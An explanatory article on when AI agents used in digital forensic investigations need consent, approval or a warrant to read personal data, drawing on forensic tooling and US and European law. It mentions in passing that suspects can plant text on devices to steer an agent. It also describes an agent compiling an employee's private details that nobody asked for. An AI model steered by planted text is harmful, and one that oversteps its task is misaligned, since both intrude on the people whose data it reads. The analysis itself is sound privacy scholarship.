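# When AI agents must get consent or approval to read personal data in investigations

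## What does an AI agent do in a digital investigation?

Digital forensics is the recovery and study of data from computers, phones and online accounts to establish what somebody did or what happened to a system. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists among its uses investigating crimes, breaches of an organisation's internal rules, and computer security incidents. The devices hold far more data than is relevant to the investigation. A phone that police seize over a stolen car also contains the owner's medical appointments, family photographs and years of messages from friends who have nothing to do with the car.

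An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task in several steps by running tools, such as file search or forensic software. The investigator directs the agent and is responsible for the investigation. A data subject is anyone whose information is in the data, such as a suspect, a victim, an employee, or a friend who once sent a text. Data subjects have long had some protection because no examiner had time to read everything. Agents weaken that protection because they can get through in minutes what would take a person days. Courts, employers and police forces therefore have to decide when an agent must get permission before it opens someone's personal files, and who may give that permission.

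### Four settings

The most familiar setting is the police search of a seized device. According to Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones*, officers used to send a phone to a laboratory, where an expert selected data on the basis of the search warrant and sent it back. Software from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that supplies police forces, now lets investigators query the seized data themselves. A sheriff's office in Texas used it to summarise a device holding 200,000 text messages. Cellebrite put Genesis, an AI agent for investigators, on general sale in June 2026. Giving investigators direct access to the data matters at least as much for privacy as the gain in speed, because the laboratory expert used to limit what they saw.

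Other companies sell similar tools. In Axios' *How AI helped the FBI investigate the White House Correspondents' Dinner attack* (2026), the forensic software firm Exterro said the FBI used its platform in the 48 hours between the attack and the charges. Exterro could not say how the bureau used it, and the FBI declined to comment.

An employer's internal investigation usually begins with a complaint or suspicion about a member of staff. Microsoft sells a tool that searches employees' emails, Teams messages, documents and prompts to its Copilot assistant. Investigators can also collect more personal material. Mondaq's *Leveraging Technology in Internal Investigations* describes an inquiry into one employee's allegedly inappropriate messages. The team collected Gmail, WhatsApp, SMS and Signal data, and 16,000 relevant documents remained after filtering.

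After a computer break-in, the machine's owner is normally a victim, and responders look for traces of the intruder. But those traces lie among the owner's files, so responders may read much the same material as a detective would.

In a query of an intelligence database, an analyst searches a large store of communications that an agency already holds for a name, a phone number or an email address. There is less public evidence about what agents do in this setting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, but it mainly covers intelligence from publicly or commercially available information and from reports on cyber threats. How an agent would behave inside a closed store of intercepted messages must therefore be inferred largely from the other three settings.

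### From the copy to the report

Kent and colleagues divide the work into four stages: collection (now more often called "acquisition"), examination, analysis and reporting. In acquisition, a specialist copies the data and usually computes a hash of it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. In examination, investigators process the copy and extract what looks relevant. In analysis, they use the extracts to answer the questions that prompted the inquiry. In reporting, they present the findings and may explain their methods.

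Examiners use language models after acquisition. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) explains that the examiner has usually preserved the original already, and the model operates on a working copy. This protects the evidence but does little to protect the data subject. The copy often includes the whole device, because nobody can tell when copying it which files will matter. The relevant files are identified during examination, which is when the agent starts work.

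### Four roles for a language model

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish four roles, in order of increasing autonomy. For privacy, the useful question about each role is who picks the material the model reads.

| Role | Example | Who picks the material |
|---|---|---|
| Translating requests into commands | An investigator types "Show me images and videos where this suspect shows up", a prompt from Exterro's demonstration to Axios, and the software runs the search | The investigator, one request at a time |
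| Triage and summary | The model condenses a long chat log or a list of files | The investigator, who hands over the log or list |
| Interpretation | The model works out what a picture shows, links names to people or reconstructs a timeline | The investigator, although the model may infer things that nobody wrote down |
| Autonomous multi-step analysis | The model plans the examination and runs one tool after another with limited oversight | The model, as it goes along |

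In the first three roles, a person has decided, at least roughly, what data to expose. An autonomous agent works in a loop that Palmieri and colleagues describe as alternating between reasoning and tool use. The model chooses an action, runs a tool, observes the result and decides again. A name in a calendar can lead it to a mailbox, and an attachment there can lead it to a folder of scans. Neither the investigator nor the agent can list in advance which files the agent will open, so permission given at the start covers files that nobody has yet identified. A suspect may also have planted text on the device to steer the agent.

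Breitinger and colleagues also separate a model's role from its powers, meaning whether it can only read or can also write, delete, run programs or reach the network. They are concerned with attacks on the investigation, where a read-only model is safer because an attacker can corrupt its conclusions but cannot use it to act on the examiner's computer. The read-only restriction is much less reassuring for the data subject, because the intrusion comes from reading, which the restriction does not limit.

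### Protocol SIFT

Protocol SIFT, an experiment at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is a public example of the autonomous role. Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief AI officer, connected Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, to the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic software that SANS maintains. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets a language model find and run outside tools. Lee writes in *Introducing Protocol SIFT* that more than 200 tools are available. The analyst states an aim in ordinary language, and the agent selects the tools, runs them, compares their results and tries another approach when one fails.

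In the best-known demonstration, Lee typed "Find Evil!" and the agent analysed a complete C drive, the main drive of a Windows computer, in 14 minutes. This included building a timeline of activity, examining the computer's memory and scanning for malicious software. Lee says the same work normally takes defenders three days, while SANS elsewhere puts it at about one day.

The agent could read almost everything. Lee's *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation* describes giving an agent root access, which is an administrator's unrestricted control of a machine. The tools in SANS's *SIFT Workstation* open Windows, Mac and Linux file systems, disk images in common formats, and captured memory. With them, the agent could read every document, photograph and saved message on an unencrypted drive, and sometimes files that the owner has deleted.

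Lee did impose limits, and they mostly concern truth. A language model can invent evidence, so the agent must run established forensic programs and interpret their output, and it may not summarise raw data directly. The system logs the model version, the prompt, the tool and the tool's output at every step. SANS assigns validation, interpretation and reporting to the investigator, and requires human oversight of all decisions. It also warns that nobody has validated Protocol SIFT for forensic soundness and that it is not admissible in court. (The subtitle of Lee's own post promises "court-admissible evidence". The SANS warning is the one to rely on.)

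There are good reasons for people to keep doing the validation, interpretation and reporting. The developer of Mulder, an agent built on Protocol SIFT, tested it on a practice case with 20 known facts. With Claude Opus 4.6, by now an older model, Mulder typically found evidence related to 95% of the facts but stated only 45% of them exactly, and about 10% of its claims contradicted the answer key. But people do this work after the agent has opened the files. Carefully checking every finding protects the data subject from a false accusation, but it doesn't prevent the agent from reading private letters that it then finds irrelevant.

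Mulder won a contest that SANS held between April and June 2026 to improve on Protocol SIFT, and SANS is adding Mulder and the runner-up to the workstation. In SANS's description of the winning designs, the model "decides what to examine next", while the surrounding software keeps the evidence read-only and rejects findings that do not trace back to a real file or log entry. Judges tried to make the entries alter evidence, but the published judging rounds include no test of whether an agent opened more than its task required. Before writing its report, Mulder checks for tools it could have run but did not, and for evidence it indexed but never cited. This thoroughness is valuable in forensics, but it works against limiting what the agent opens.

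The *Digital Forensic Investigation Report* (2026) describes one of Mulder's own investigations, which examined a practice disk from the work computer of a fictional employee, Fred Rocba, whose employer suspected a break-in. In about an hour and 292 tool calls, the agent established that outsiders had been guessing passwords from four internet addresses and that none had got in. It also found some email addresses and a web domain with odd, vaguely threatening names. To find out whether they belonged to an attacker, it compared them with Rocba's browser history, cached email data, cloud storage records and a LinkedIn reference, and concluded that they were his own. The report lists his private email accounts, his personal website and four colleagues' work addresses. The agent had a sensible reason for the check, but nobody had asked it to compile details of Rocba's private life, and the report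 doesn't record anyone deciding that it should.

### Scope, proportionality and metadata

Three ideas help identify what, if anything, went wrong there. Scope is the set of people, places, dates, types of data and purposes that a permission covers. The instruction "Find out whether anyone broke into this computer in November" gives a purpose and a period but doesn't limit the types of data. Staying within scope is also a selling point. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026) introduces Cellebrite's Genesis as a tool that lets investigators stay within the scope of a warrant.

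Proportionality requires that an intrusion be suited to a legitimate aim, go no further than the aim needs, and be justified by the aim's importance. A step can fall within scope and still fail this test. Investigators could disagree about Rocba's case. The agent had found no traffic from suspicious programs to the odd-looking domain, and one investigator might have thought that sufficient, while another might have wanted the further check because intruders do disguise their servers.

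Metadata is information about a file or message, such as its date, size, sender and name, as opposed to its content. An agent can often search the metadata first and open the content only when the metadata gives it a reason to. Commercial tools do not necessarily work this way. *Introducing Microsoft Purview Data Security Investigations* (Cavanell, 2025) advertises the product for going beyond "superficial metadata" to the content of files, emails and messages. Metadata can also reveal personal information, as with a file named "letter to divorce lawyer".

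### Consent, legal authorisation and approval

People use "permission" for three different things. Legal authorisation is a legal power to search, such as one given by a warrant, a statute or an employer's lawful right to investigate. Consent is agreement to the search by the person whose data or device it is. Approval is a decision by someone other than the agent to let the agent take a particular step within the legal authorisation.

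Suppose a company suspects an engineer, Maria, of sending designs to a competitor, and sets an agent to search her work laptop. The company has legal authorisation for this. According to Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026), American employers, for instance, have wide latitude over the devices and email accounts they issue, including draft emails. Nobody has asked for Maria's consent, and the company may not need it to search the laptop. Then the agent finds a backup of Maria's private phone on the disk. The investigator has set the agent to stop at personal backups, so it stops and asks for approval. The agent still lacks Maria's consent, and until someone answers, it also lacks approval to read the backup.

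If the investigator clicks "allow", the agent has approval, but the search may still be unlawful, because the employer's right to search its own laptop may not extend to the contents of a private phone. If Maria instead agrees to a search of the backup for messages to the competitor in March, the agent has her consent for that search only. In some circumstances, her consent can stand in for the missing legal authorisation. The investigator must still decide whether to allow the search. If the company's mail server already shows who sent the designs, the agent has no good reason to open the backup, even with Maria's consent.

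## Does it count as a search if only the AI reads the file?

Suppose the agent on Maria's laptop doesn't stop when it reaches the backup of her phone. It reads all 9,000 messages, finds nothing about the competitor, and reports only that the backup contains nothing relevant. No person has read any of the messages. Whether anyone has searched Maria's phone depends on whether the intrusion begins when the machine opens the file or only when a person can see something.

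A great deal turns on this in the United States. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. If a step is not a search or a seizure at all, police need neither a warrant nor a good reason for it under that amendment. (The amendment does not bind a private employer such as Maria's. European data protection law binds employers as well as police.)

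### What a person gets to see

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, has developed the first answer in detail. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) asks how to measure a search in which officials run a filter through a huge database and get back a list of hits. The search could be measured by the size of the database, the setting of the filter or the content of the list. Courts need to know which, because a small search ordinarily requires a warrant, while a limitless one is unconstitutional even with a warrant. Kerr would measure mainly by the filter setting. He argues that the extent of a search depends on what information it exposes to human observation, directly or by implication.

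The output alone doesn't show how far a search went, because what it implies depends on the question. If an investigator asks whether any message in Maria's backup mentions a pregnancy and the software returns "no", the investigator has learned something intimate from a single word. The same "no" reveals very little if the question was whether she wrote to the competitor's sales office.

*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) applied this to a case in which police had obtained from Google the locations of phones near a bank robbery. Google had to scan the records of millions of accounts to find the few that matched. Kerr argued that the police had not searched the accounts that didn't match, just as a drug-sniffing dog that walks past a suitcase without reacting has not searched it. "A digital filter is dumb," he wrote. It works like a key tried in a lock, which either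 fits or doesn't and gives no view of the room behind the door. He added that the size of the database reflects how a company designed its network, which shouldn't determine constitutional rights. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) left the dispute over the warrant's breadth to a lower court, but observed that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds. That observation fits a test based on filter settings better than one based on results.

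### Automated processing at the NSA and the CIA

American intelligence agencies already work under a similar rule. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies and networks, without a warrant for each target. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the databases too. Before querying the data, an analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a recorded factual justification. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how two agencies brought automated tools into this system.

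In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) revised its procedures so that "processing" did not count as a query. Processing means making raw data intelligible, or any machine-initiated action that identifies, curates, labels or organises it. An action is not processing if it presents information for human inspection, or if, without human inspection, it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigative, analytical or preventive purposes.

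The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the procedures, approved the change. It reasoned that privacy concerns arise when someone discloses or uses an American's information, and that making data searchable by machine does not raise them by itself. The court also approved a classified NSA system that creates smaller datasets from the main pool, because analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to see their contents. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that mines data as it arrives. CIA analysts must opt in to the tool when they submit a query, and it returns only information related to the query's terms. The court weighed the government's strong interest in foreign intelligence against what it considered a minimal intrusion.

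The tools are secret, but the note infers that they resemble a search engine with a language model inside. Such an engine uses the model to turn every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares each query with those numbers. If the inference is right, a model has in some sense read every message before any analyst asks a question. Software that indexed a seized phone this way would, in the same sense, have read all the owner's messages on the first day.

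The note proposes "human observability" as the test that explains the court's rulings. On this account, information inside an automated system is inert, and the law should scrutinise whatever moves it out. The court had raised the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without any official being involved. A test that required a human reader would miss that harm. The note replies that people can observe the listing itself, so the algorithm has moved information out of the system even though nobody read the file.

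The note concludes that AI processes "likely cannot extend past database server racks" and that people must run the queries. Analysts must justify a query before they see the data, and according to the note, current AI probably cannot give a factual reason for a query without reading the data first. The note also raises a concern about the NSA's definition. Section 702 contains no exemption for processing, so some intelligence analysis could take place outside the limits that Congress set.

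### Machine reading as an intrusion

At the NSA, a step labelled "processing" falls outside the query rules, but under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, processing personal data brings the step within the law. The regulation defines processing as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means", and gives retrieval and consultation as examples. A separate EU directive uses the same definition for police work. An agent that opens Maria's messages has therefore processed her data, and the data of everyone who wrote to her, even if it reports nothing.

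The agent's reading can still be lawful, but the employer needs a lawful basis and a specified purpose, and may not process more data than the purpose requires. The definition doesn't require anyone to approve each file. However, the employer can't dismiss a complaint by pointing out that only software read the messages. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice similarly treated automated analysis of people's traffic and location data as a serious interference in itself.

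The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, has added a sense of degree. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which a British agency copied communications in vast quantities and searched them afterwards. The judges divided the operation into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a time.
2. Computers apply selectors, such as an email address, to the stored material.
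3. Analysts examine what the selectors have picked out.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

The right to respect for private life and correspondence, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, applies at every stage of the process, and the interference with that right grows at each stage. The court did not consider the interference particularly significant when data is intercepted and immediately discarded. It thought safeguards were most needed at the end, when an analyst examines a particular person's information. But storing private data already interferes with the right, even if the data is coded and only a computer can make it intelligible.

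The safeguards follow the same progression. An independent body should authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its object and scope. A selector tied to an identifiable person then needs its own prior authorisation inside the agency, with recorded reasons. The British system met neither requirement, because a government minister approved the warrants and analysts could search for a named individual without prior approval. Warrant applications also did not describe the categories of selectors.

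The European position therefore always treats a machine scan as an intrusion, but a less serious one than a human reading the file. The difference matters because a flat ban on machine reading would rule out programs that protect privacy. For example, a program that hides Maria's medical messages from the investigator has to read them to recognise them. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues for similarly protective scans, which report private details only at a high threshold of confidence, such as probable cause, and withhold details that are unlikely to be relevant to the investigation.

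### When software flags a file and an officer opens it

American courts have dealt with machine reading most directly in cases where a company ran the software and police then looked at the result. In January 2023 Snapchat flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account as known child sexual abuse material. It used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compares a file's hash values with those of material already identified as abusive. Nobody at Snapchat or the national clearinghouse that receives such reports watched the video. An analyst at the Wisconsin Department of Justice and later a county detective each opened it without a warrant. The detective then got a warrant for Gasper's home and devices, and police found ten illegal files on his phone.

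The legal argument was about the private search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so police may look again at what a private party has already searched, as long as they don't go further. In the leading case, employees of a parcel company opened a damaged package, saw bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The US Supreme Court allowed the agents to reopen the package because it was virtually certain to contain nothing else of significance. Gasper argued that the Wisconsin officials had gone further than Snapchat, because they were the first people to see the video.

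The majority in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Michael Joseph Gasper*, decided in January 2026, disagreed, holding that the doctrine "does not require that a person actually view the evidence". It reasoned that Snapchat's software had already scanned the file and the match made its contents virtually certain, so an officer who then opened it was not conducting a new search. The majority drew on the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had asked why the law should penalise a scan for being more accurate than a human glance. Five of the seven justices joined, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

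Two other federal appeals courts had reached the opposite result. In *United States v. Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) and *United States v. Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024), officers had also opened files that software had flagged and no company employee had viewed. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, both courts held that the officers exceeded the private search because they saw details that the match had not revealed. Justice Dallet, who rejected the Wisconsin majority's reasoning, quoted the Maher court's statement that a hash match "revealed nothing" about what in particular the file depicted. The majority thought it inconsistent to say that a man has no privacy in a file but still has privacy in its details.

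Justice Crawford, dissenting in part, wrote that a scan gives "only a binary determination", and a tentative one. She compared it to a tip about a drug house, where police need a warrant to go in and check even if the tip is reliable. She describes what people had learned more accurately than the majority does, since nobody handling the report could have described the video until the analyst played it. The majority's better point is that a match with a known file left little doubt that the video was illegal, whatever its details.

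Police could probably have got a warrant without watching the video. The Maher court accepted that a report of this kind can justify warrants for the suspect's accounts and home. In a separate opinion, Justice Ziegler, who wrote the Gasper majority, used this as an argument for watching the video first, because watching one flagged video is much less intrusive than searching a house. Victims may well prefer that only a machine looks, and Ziegler pointed out that more people would see a child's abuse if company employees had to watch every video before police could.

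The question remains difficult for police. Gasper petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review in April 2026 (docket, *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin*, 2026). In *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, Wallentine still advises officers to get a warrant before opening a file that a computer program has flagged, because many courts disagree with the Wisconsin ruling. Andreas Rauch Sharak could not have made Gasper's argument in the companion case, because a Google employee had viewed the flagged files before police did, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026).

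*Gasper* favours the police, perhaps unexpectedly, by treating a machine's reading as a search that used up the owner's privacy. *Wilson* and *Maher* treat the first human look as the important event, and protect the owner more. Government lawyers who rely on *Gasper* when a company's software reads a file may find it harder to argue that police software doesn't search a file by reading it. The two arguments are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because *Gasper* concerned only how far a private search had gone.

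*Gasper* would also be hard to extend to an AI agent. A hash match ties one file to one known file. If an agent reported that some of Maria's messages suggest a leak, and her employer gave police that summary, an officer who opened the messages would learn much that the summary left out and might find that the agent had misread them. Mulder's results on its practice case fell far short of virtual certainty.

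### An agent that shows nobody the text

The key in Kerr's analogy doesn't read the letters behind the door, but an AI agent would read them, and what it read would affect what it did next. The *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* note reports that Kerr exempts AI queries from his analysis because the models are black boxes, although the abstract of his article lists such queries among its applications. Either way, the argument in his brief assumes a mechanical filter, so it can't simply be applied to agents.

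The exposure view extends easily to summaries. If the agent writes that Maria spent March arranging treatment for a sick child, the investigator has learned the content of private messages without reading any. Because information has reached a person, this would count as a search under both Kerr's test and the note's.

Inferences are harder to assess. An agent might conclude from call times, a pharmacy receipt and gaps in a calendar that Maria is pregnant, even though that isn't written in any file. Measuring a scan by its filter setting works when someone fixes the setting in advance and can tell what a hit or a miss would reveal. The instruction "Find out whether Maria leaked the designs" doesn't fix such a setting, because almost anything on the phone could turn out to be relevant. Kerr's test, applied consistently, should probably treat this instruction as a very broad search. The dumb-filter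 argument would therefore give investigators who want agents to search freely less support than they expect.

The exposure view is weakest when the agent uses what it has read to decide where to look next. Say a message in the backup mentions money that Maria owes her brother. The agent opens the brother's emails, then a shared folder of bank statements, where it finds an invoice addressed to the competitor. It reports only the invoice. The investigator never sees the message about the debt, even though that message brought the brother's finances into the inquiry. If only human exposure counts, the agent intruded on nobody until it reported the invoice, though the brother would presumably think it had intruded on him earlier.

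The NSA's wording fits this case better than the theory behind it. An agent that labels the message about the debt is organising data. One that relies on the message to open another person's files is, on a natural reading, making "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, whether or not anyone is watching. This reading extrapolates from a definition the NSA wrote for database tools. A defender of the agent could reply that choosing the next file is just more organising, and that nothing has left the machine. But the choice helps determine whom the investigator ends up suspecting, so information that is supposed to be inert has a considerable effect.

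The information may not stay with the AI. When a tool outputs the text of a private message, Protocol SIFT's log contains the message, and an investigator with access to the log can read it. If the test is what people *can* observe, rather than what they have observed, the exposure has arguably already occurred. An organisation that wanted to rely on the exposure view would have to prevent investigators from accessing the text in its logs.

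### Where approval belongs on each view

The table applies both views to Maria's case. The right-hand column adapts the stages of *Big Brother Watch* to a single device, a situation the judges in that case were not considering.

| What the agent does | Intrusion begins with human exposure | Intrusion begins with machine access |
|---|---|---|
| Indexes the copy or matches hashes | Needs no separate approval | Needs authorisation at the outset, with a stated purpose and scope |
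| Opens Maria's messages | Needs no approval while the text stays sealed off | Needs approval first |
| Uses a message to move on to her brother's files | Needs none on the strict view, but does need approval if "affirmative use" counts | Needs fresh approval, because the agent is turning to another identifiable person |
| Shows the investigator an extract, summary or inference | Needs approval first | Needs approval, with the strictest safeguards |

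The left-hand column is reasonable for a fixed filter, because someone can approve the search terms at the start and files that don't match are effectively unread from their owner's point of view. The right-hand column is safer for an agent that interprets content and chooses its own path, because the agent will have made the choices that most needed checking before anything reaches the investigator.

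Someone who approves what the agent may show has to look at the material, so that person should be outside the investigation. Someone who approves access has only metadata and the agent's stated reason to go on. In the search of a single laptop, an agent seems able to give such a reason without reading the material first, though the *Texas Law Review* note doubts that an AI can. For example, the agent may already have found, in work files it had approval to read, that Maria exchanged phone numbers with the competitor's sales director on 3 March. It can offer that as grounds for opening her messages to that number in the following days. If it has found nothing like this, the approver has a good reason to refuse.

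## When must a court or other authority approve first?

An investigator's approval can't replace legal authorisation. Employers and people responding to a computer break-in mostly examine machines that they or their clients own, so they rarely need a court's permission. Police usually need it before an agent opens anything on a suspect's phone. The court decides whose data police may search and what evidence they may look for, but it often leaves open how they search, which matters more when an agent chooses its own steps.

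### Phones and location records

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Police in San Diego had stopped David Riley for expired registration tags, found guns in his car, arrested him and looked through his phone. Photographs on it helped connect him to an earlier shooting. Police may ordinarily search an arrested person's belongings without a warrant, but the Court considered searching a phone's contents very different. Police can still search a phone without a warrant in an emergency, such as a child abduction.

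The government had suggested that agencies could write protocols for handling data that a phone stores online. Chief Justice Roberts called this probably a good idea, but wrote that the Founders "did not fight a revolution to gain the right to government agency ...". A court would presumably give the same answer to a police force that relied on its AI agent's built-in limits instead of getting a warrant.

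*Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the bank robbery case in which Kerr filed his brief, concerned location records that police obtained from Google with a warrant. According to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026), Google first gave police anonymised data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour window. Police narrowed the list, and Google then gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

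On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government argued that the data covered only about two hours of Chatrie's movements, and that he had chosen to share it with Google. The majority answered that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that people don't give up Fourth Amendment protection by accepting an app's terms of service. An investigator would therefore struggle to argue that an agent needs no warrant because it will look at a phone only briefly.

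The majority left the warrant's validity to a lower court, but Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have decided that question against the police. She thought Google and the police had too much discretion because no judge supervised the stages in which they narrowed the list. An AI agent also narrows its search in stages, so her objection would apply fairly strongly to it. But only two justices have endorsed that objection so far.

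### What a warrant must describe

To get a warrant, American police must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The warrant must also describe "particularly" where they may search and what they may seize. *Making Warrants Great Again*, an April 2026 paper by Granick, a lawyer who litigated digital search cases for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), separates two faults that people often confuse. An overbroad warrant covers things for which police have no probable cause. A warrant that lacks particularity doesn't state its limits clearly enough to restrain the officers who carry it out.

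Suppose Maria's employer reports the leak, and police apply to search her phone. A warrant for "all data" would be overbroad, because nothing suggests that her medical records contain evidence. A warrant for "evidence of the leak" would have a proper aim but give police little guidance on where to look. A warrant for messages between Maria and the competitor's staff in March would be much narrower and give police much clearer guidance.

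Officers searching a house for a rifle can't open a spice box, because a rifle wouldn't fit inside. Size doesn't limit the search of a phone in this way, since a photograph of a stolen design could be in almost any folder. American courts disagree about how far the wording of the warrant must limit the search instead. Granick cites decisions in Maryland and Georgia against warrants that let police search everything on a phone. In Oregon, a warrant covered a man's internet searches on the day of a death, and the state's supreme court held that police broke the warrant's terms by examining earlier weeks and months. Pennsylvania's supreme court, by contrast, upheld a warrant for every device in a home in a case about child sexual abuse material, and held that the warrant didn't need to specify a date, file type or program.

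Search terms can also be too broad. In *Armendariz*, a federal appeals court held that a warrant to search a protester's devices lacked particularity. The warrant allowed searches for words including "pig", "bike" and "human", with no limit on dates. An instruction such as "find anything relevant to the protest" would give an agent even more latitude.

Even a well-drafted warrant can leave open how a device should be searched. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets police seize or copy a whole device first and search it later. The deadline for carrying out the warrant covers only the seizure or on-site copying. The later review must be consistent with the warrant, but the rule doesn't specify which files to open first, which tools to use or when to stop. Someone therefore has to turn the warrant into instructions for the AI agent, and the rule doesn't require a judge to see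 them.

### Evidence of a different crime

Police who are lawfully searching for one thing may seize evidence of another crime if they come across it. Under this plain view rule, they must be entitled to be where they are and to reach the object, and its link to a crime must be immediately apparent. They may not investigate further to establish that link. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), officers investigating a shooting noticed an expensive stereo in a shabby flat and moved it to read the serial numbers. The Supreme Court treated moving the stereo as a new search, which needed its own probable cause.

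*United States v. Carey* (1999) is the best-known case applying this rule to computers. A detective had a warrant to search Patrick Carey's computers for records of drug dealing. Keyword searches found nothing useful. The detective then opened an image file, saw child sexual abuse material, and opened many more image files. The Tenth Circuit accepted that he had found the first image by accident, but held that he needed a second warrant once he abandoned the drug search to look for more images. Two years later, in *United States v. Walser*, the same court approved the conduct of an officer who found a similar image, stopped, and got a new warrant.

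The Fourth Circuit took a much more permissive view in *United States v. Williams* (2010). It reasoned that a warrant to search a computer implicitly allows officers to open every file and look at it at least briefly, so anything obviously criminal in those files is in plain view. In practice, this rule was limited by how many files a person could open. An AI agent can open all of them, so under *Williams* the plain view rule could extend to practically the whole device.

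*Carey* is safer for the data subject but hard to apply to agents, because the court relied on the detective having switched from one search to another. An agent can look for drug records and evidence of every other offence in a single pass, without switching. A court would do better to examine what the investigator told the agent to look for and what the agent did after its first unexpected find. If an agent suspects tax fraud only after comparing a bank statement, a calendar and several messages, nothing criminal was immediately apparent in any one of them, and *Hicks* can be read as treating the comparison as a further search.

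Police can follow *Walser* without giving up the original search. The agent records where the unexpected file is, opens no more files to investigate the second crime and continues looking for drug records, while the investigator asks a judge for another warrant. Granick would go further and prohibit using irrelevant data as evidence of other offences. She cites *State v. Serrano* (2023), which held that irrelevant material found during a lawful search could not even support a second warrant. Her rule would remove much of the incentive to search widely, but it could do serious harm in cases like *Carey*, where the unexpected evidence may concern a child who is still in danger.

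### Search instructions in the warrant

Some judges have tried to control how officers search by writing instructions, called search protocols, into the warrant. These might require officers to run keyword searches before opening any files, or have specialists outside the investigation separate the relevant data.

In *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure* (2010), Kerr opposed letting magistrates set conditions on how officers carry out computer warrants. He argued that the law has magistrates decide whether police have probable cause and whether the warrant is specific enough, while officers decide how to carry it out and courts review that afterwards. He also thought magistrates would often choose bad conditions, because they hear only from the government and must decide before anyone knows what is on the drive or how the suspect has hidden it. If officers simply obey each magistrate's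 conditions, higher courts also get fewer chances to work out what the Constitution requires.

Paul Ohm, another law professor, replied that a hard drive contains so much irrelevant material that a magistrate may need to set conditions to stop the warrant from becoming a general one. In 2012, Vermont's supreme court largely agreed, upholding nine of the ten conditions a judge had attached to a computer warrant. It rejected the one that barred police from relying on the plain view rule.

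Granick accepts that seizing too much data is often reasonable, because officers would otherwise have to spend weeks in people's homes sorting files. But courts allowed this as a convenience, and it doesn't justify reading everything police have taken. In the ACLU's experience, officers have clicked through files at their own discretion, looked for evidence of other crimes and generally kept no search logs. Granick wants courts to require search protocols and a record of every query, either in the warrant or through review after the search.

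She also expects software to help, since investigators can filter by date, file type or application, which exposes less than opening files by hand. The research group Upturn, however, has concluded that forensic tools are too powerful for police to use at all. Some tools estimate the probability that a picture shows drugs or weapons, and she asks whether a 20 percent probability gives police probable cause to open the file. Agents raise the same difficulty because they often have to guess from a file's name or surroundings whether it is worth reading.

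Kerr's objection to instructions in advance is stronger for agents in one respect, because an agent's path depends on what it finds, and a magistrate who tried to list the permitted steps would probably get them wrong. But agents make it easier to check compliance. An investigator has to write out the agent's task, and software can log each file the agent opens, whereas a detective may never write down why they opened a folder. A judge could leave the method to police and still require them to submit the agent's instructions with the application and the log after the search. Kerr has since argued for restricting the use of irrelevant data after a search, so he and Granick disagree more about when to impose limits than about whether they are needed.

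A judge exercised control both before and after the January 2026 search of reporter Hannah Natanson's home. By his account, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises*, he rejected the government's first proposed warrant because of its scope and its apparent attempt to identify her confidential sources. He rejected a second version too, then spent five hours in meetings and calls about the application. After the search, he decided that the court would review the seized documents. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) upheld that decision in May over the government's objections. A judge could not give this much attention to each of the hundreds of steps an agent may take.

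### Searching an old copy again

When a case ends, police often still have a full copy of the device. Kerr (2025), in *Searching Old Digital Haystacks*, compares this copy to a haystack the government keeps in case it later wants to look for different needles. AI agents increase the temptation to search old copies because they make searching easy.

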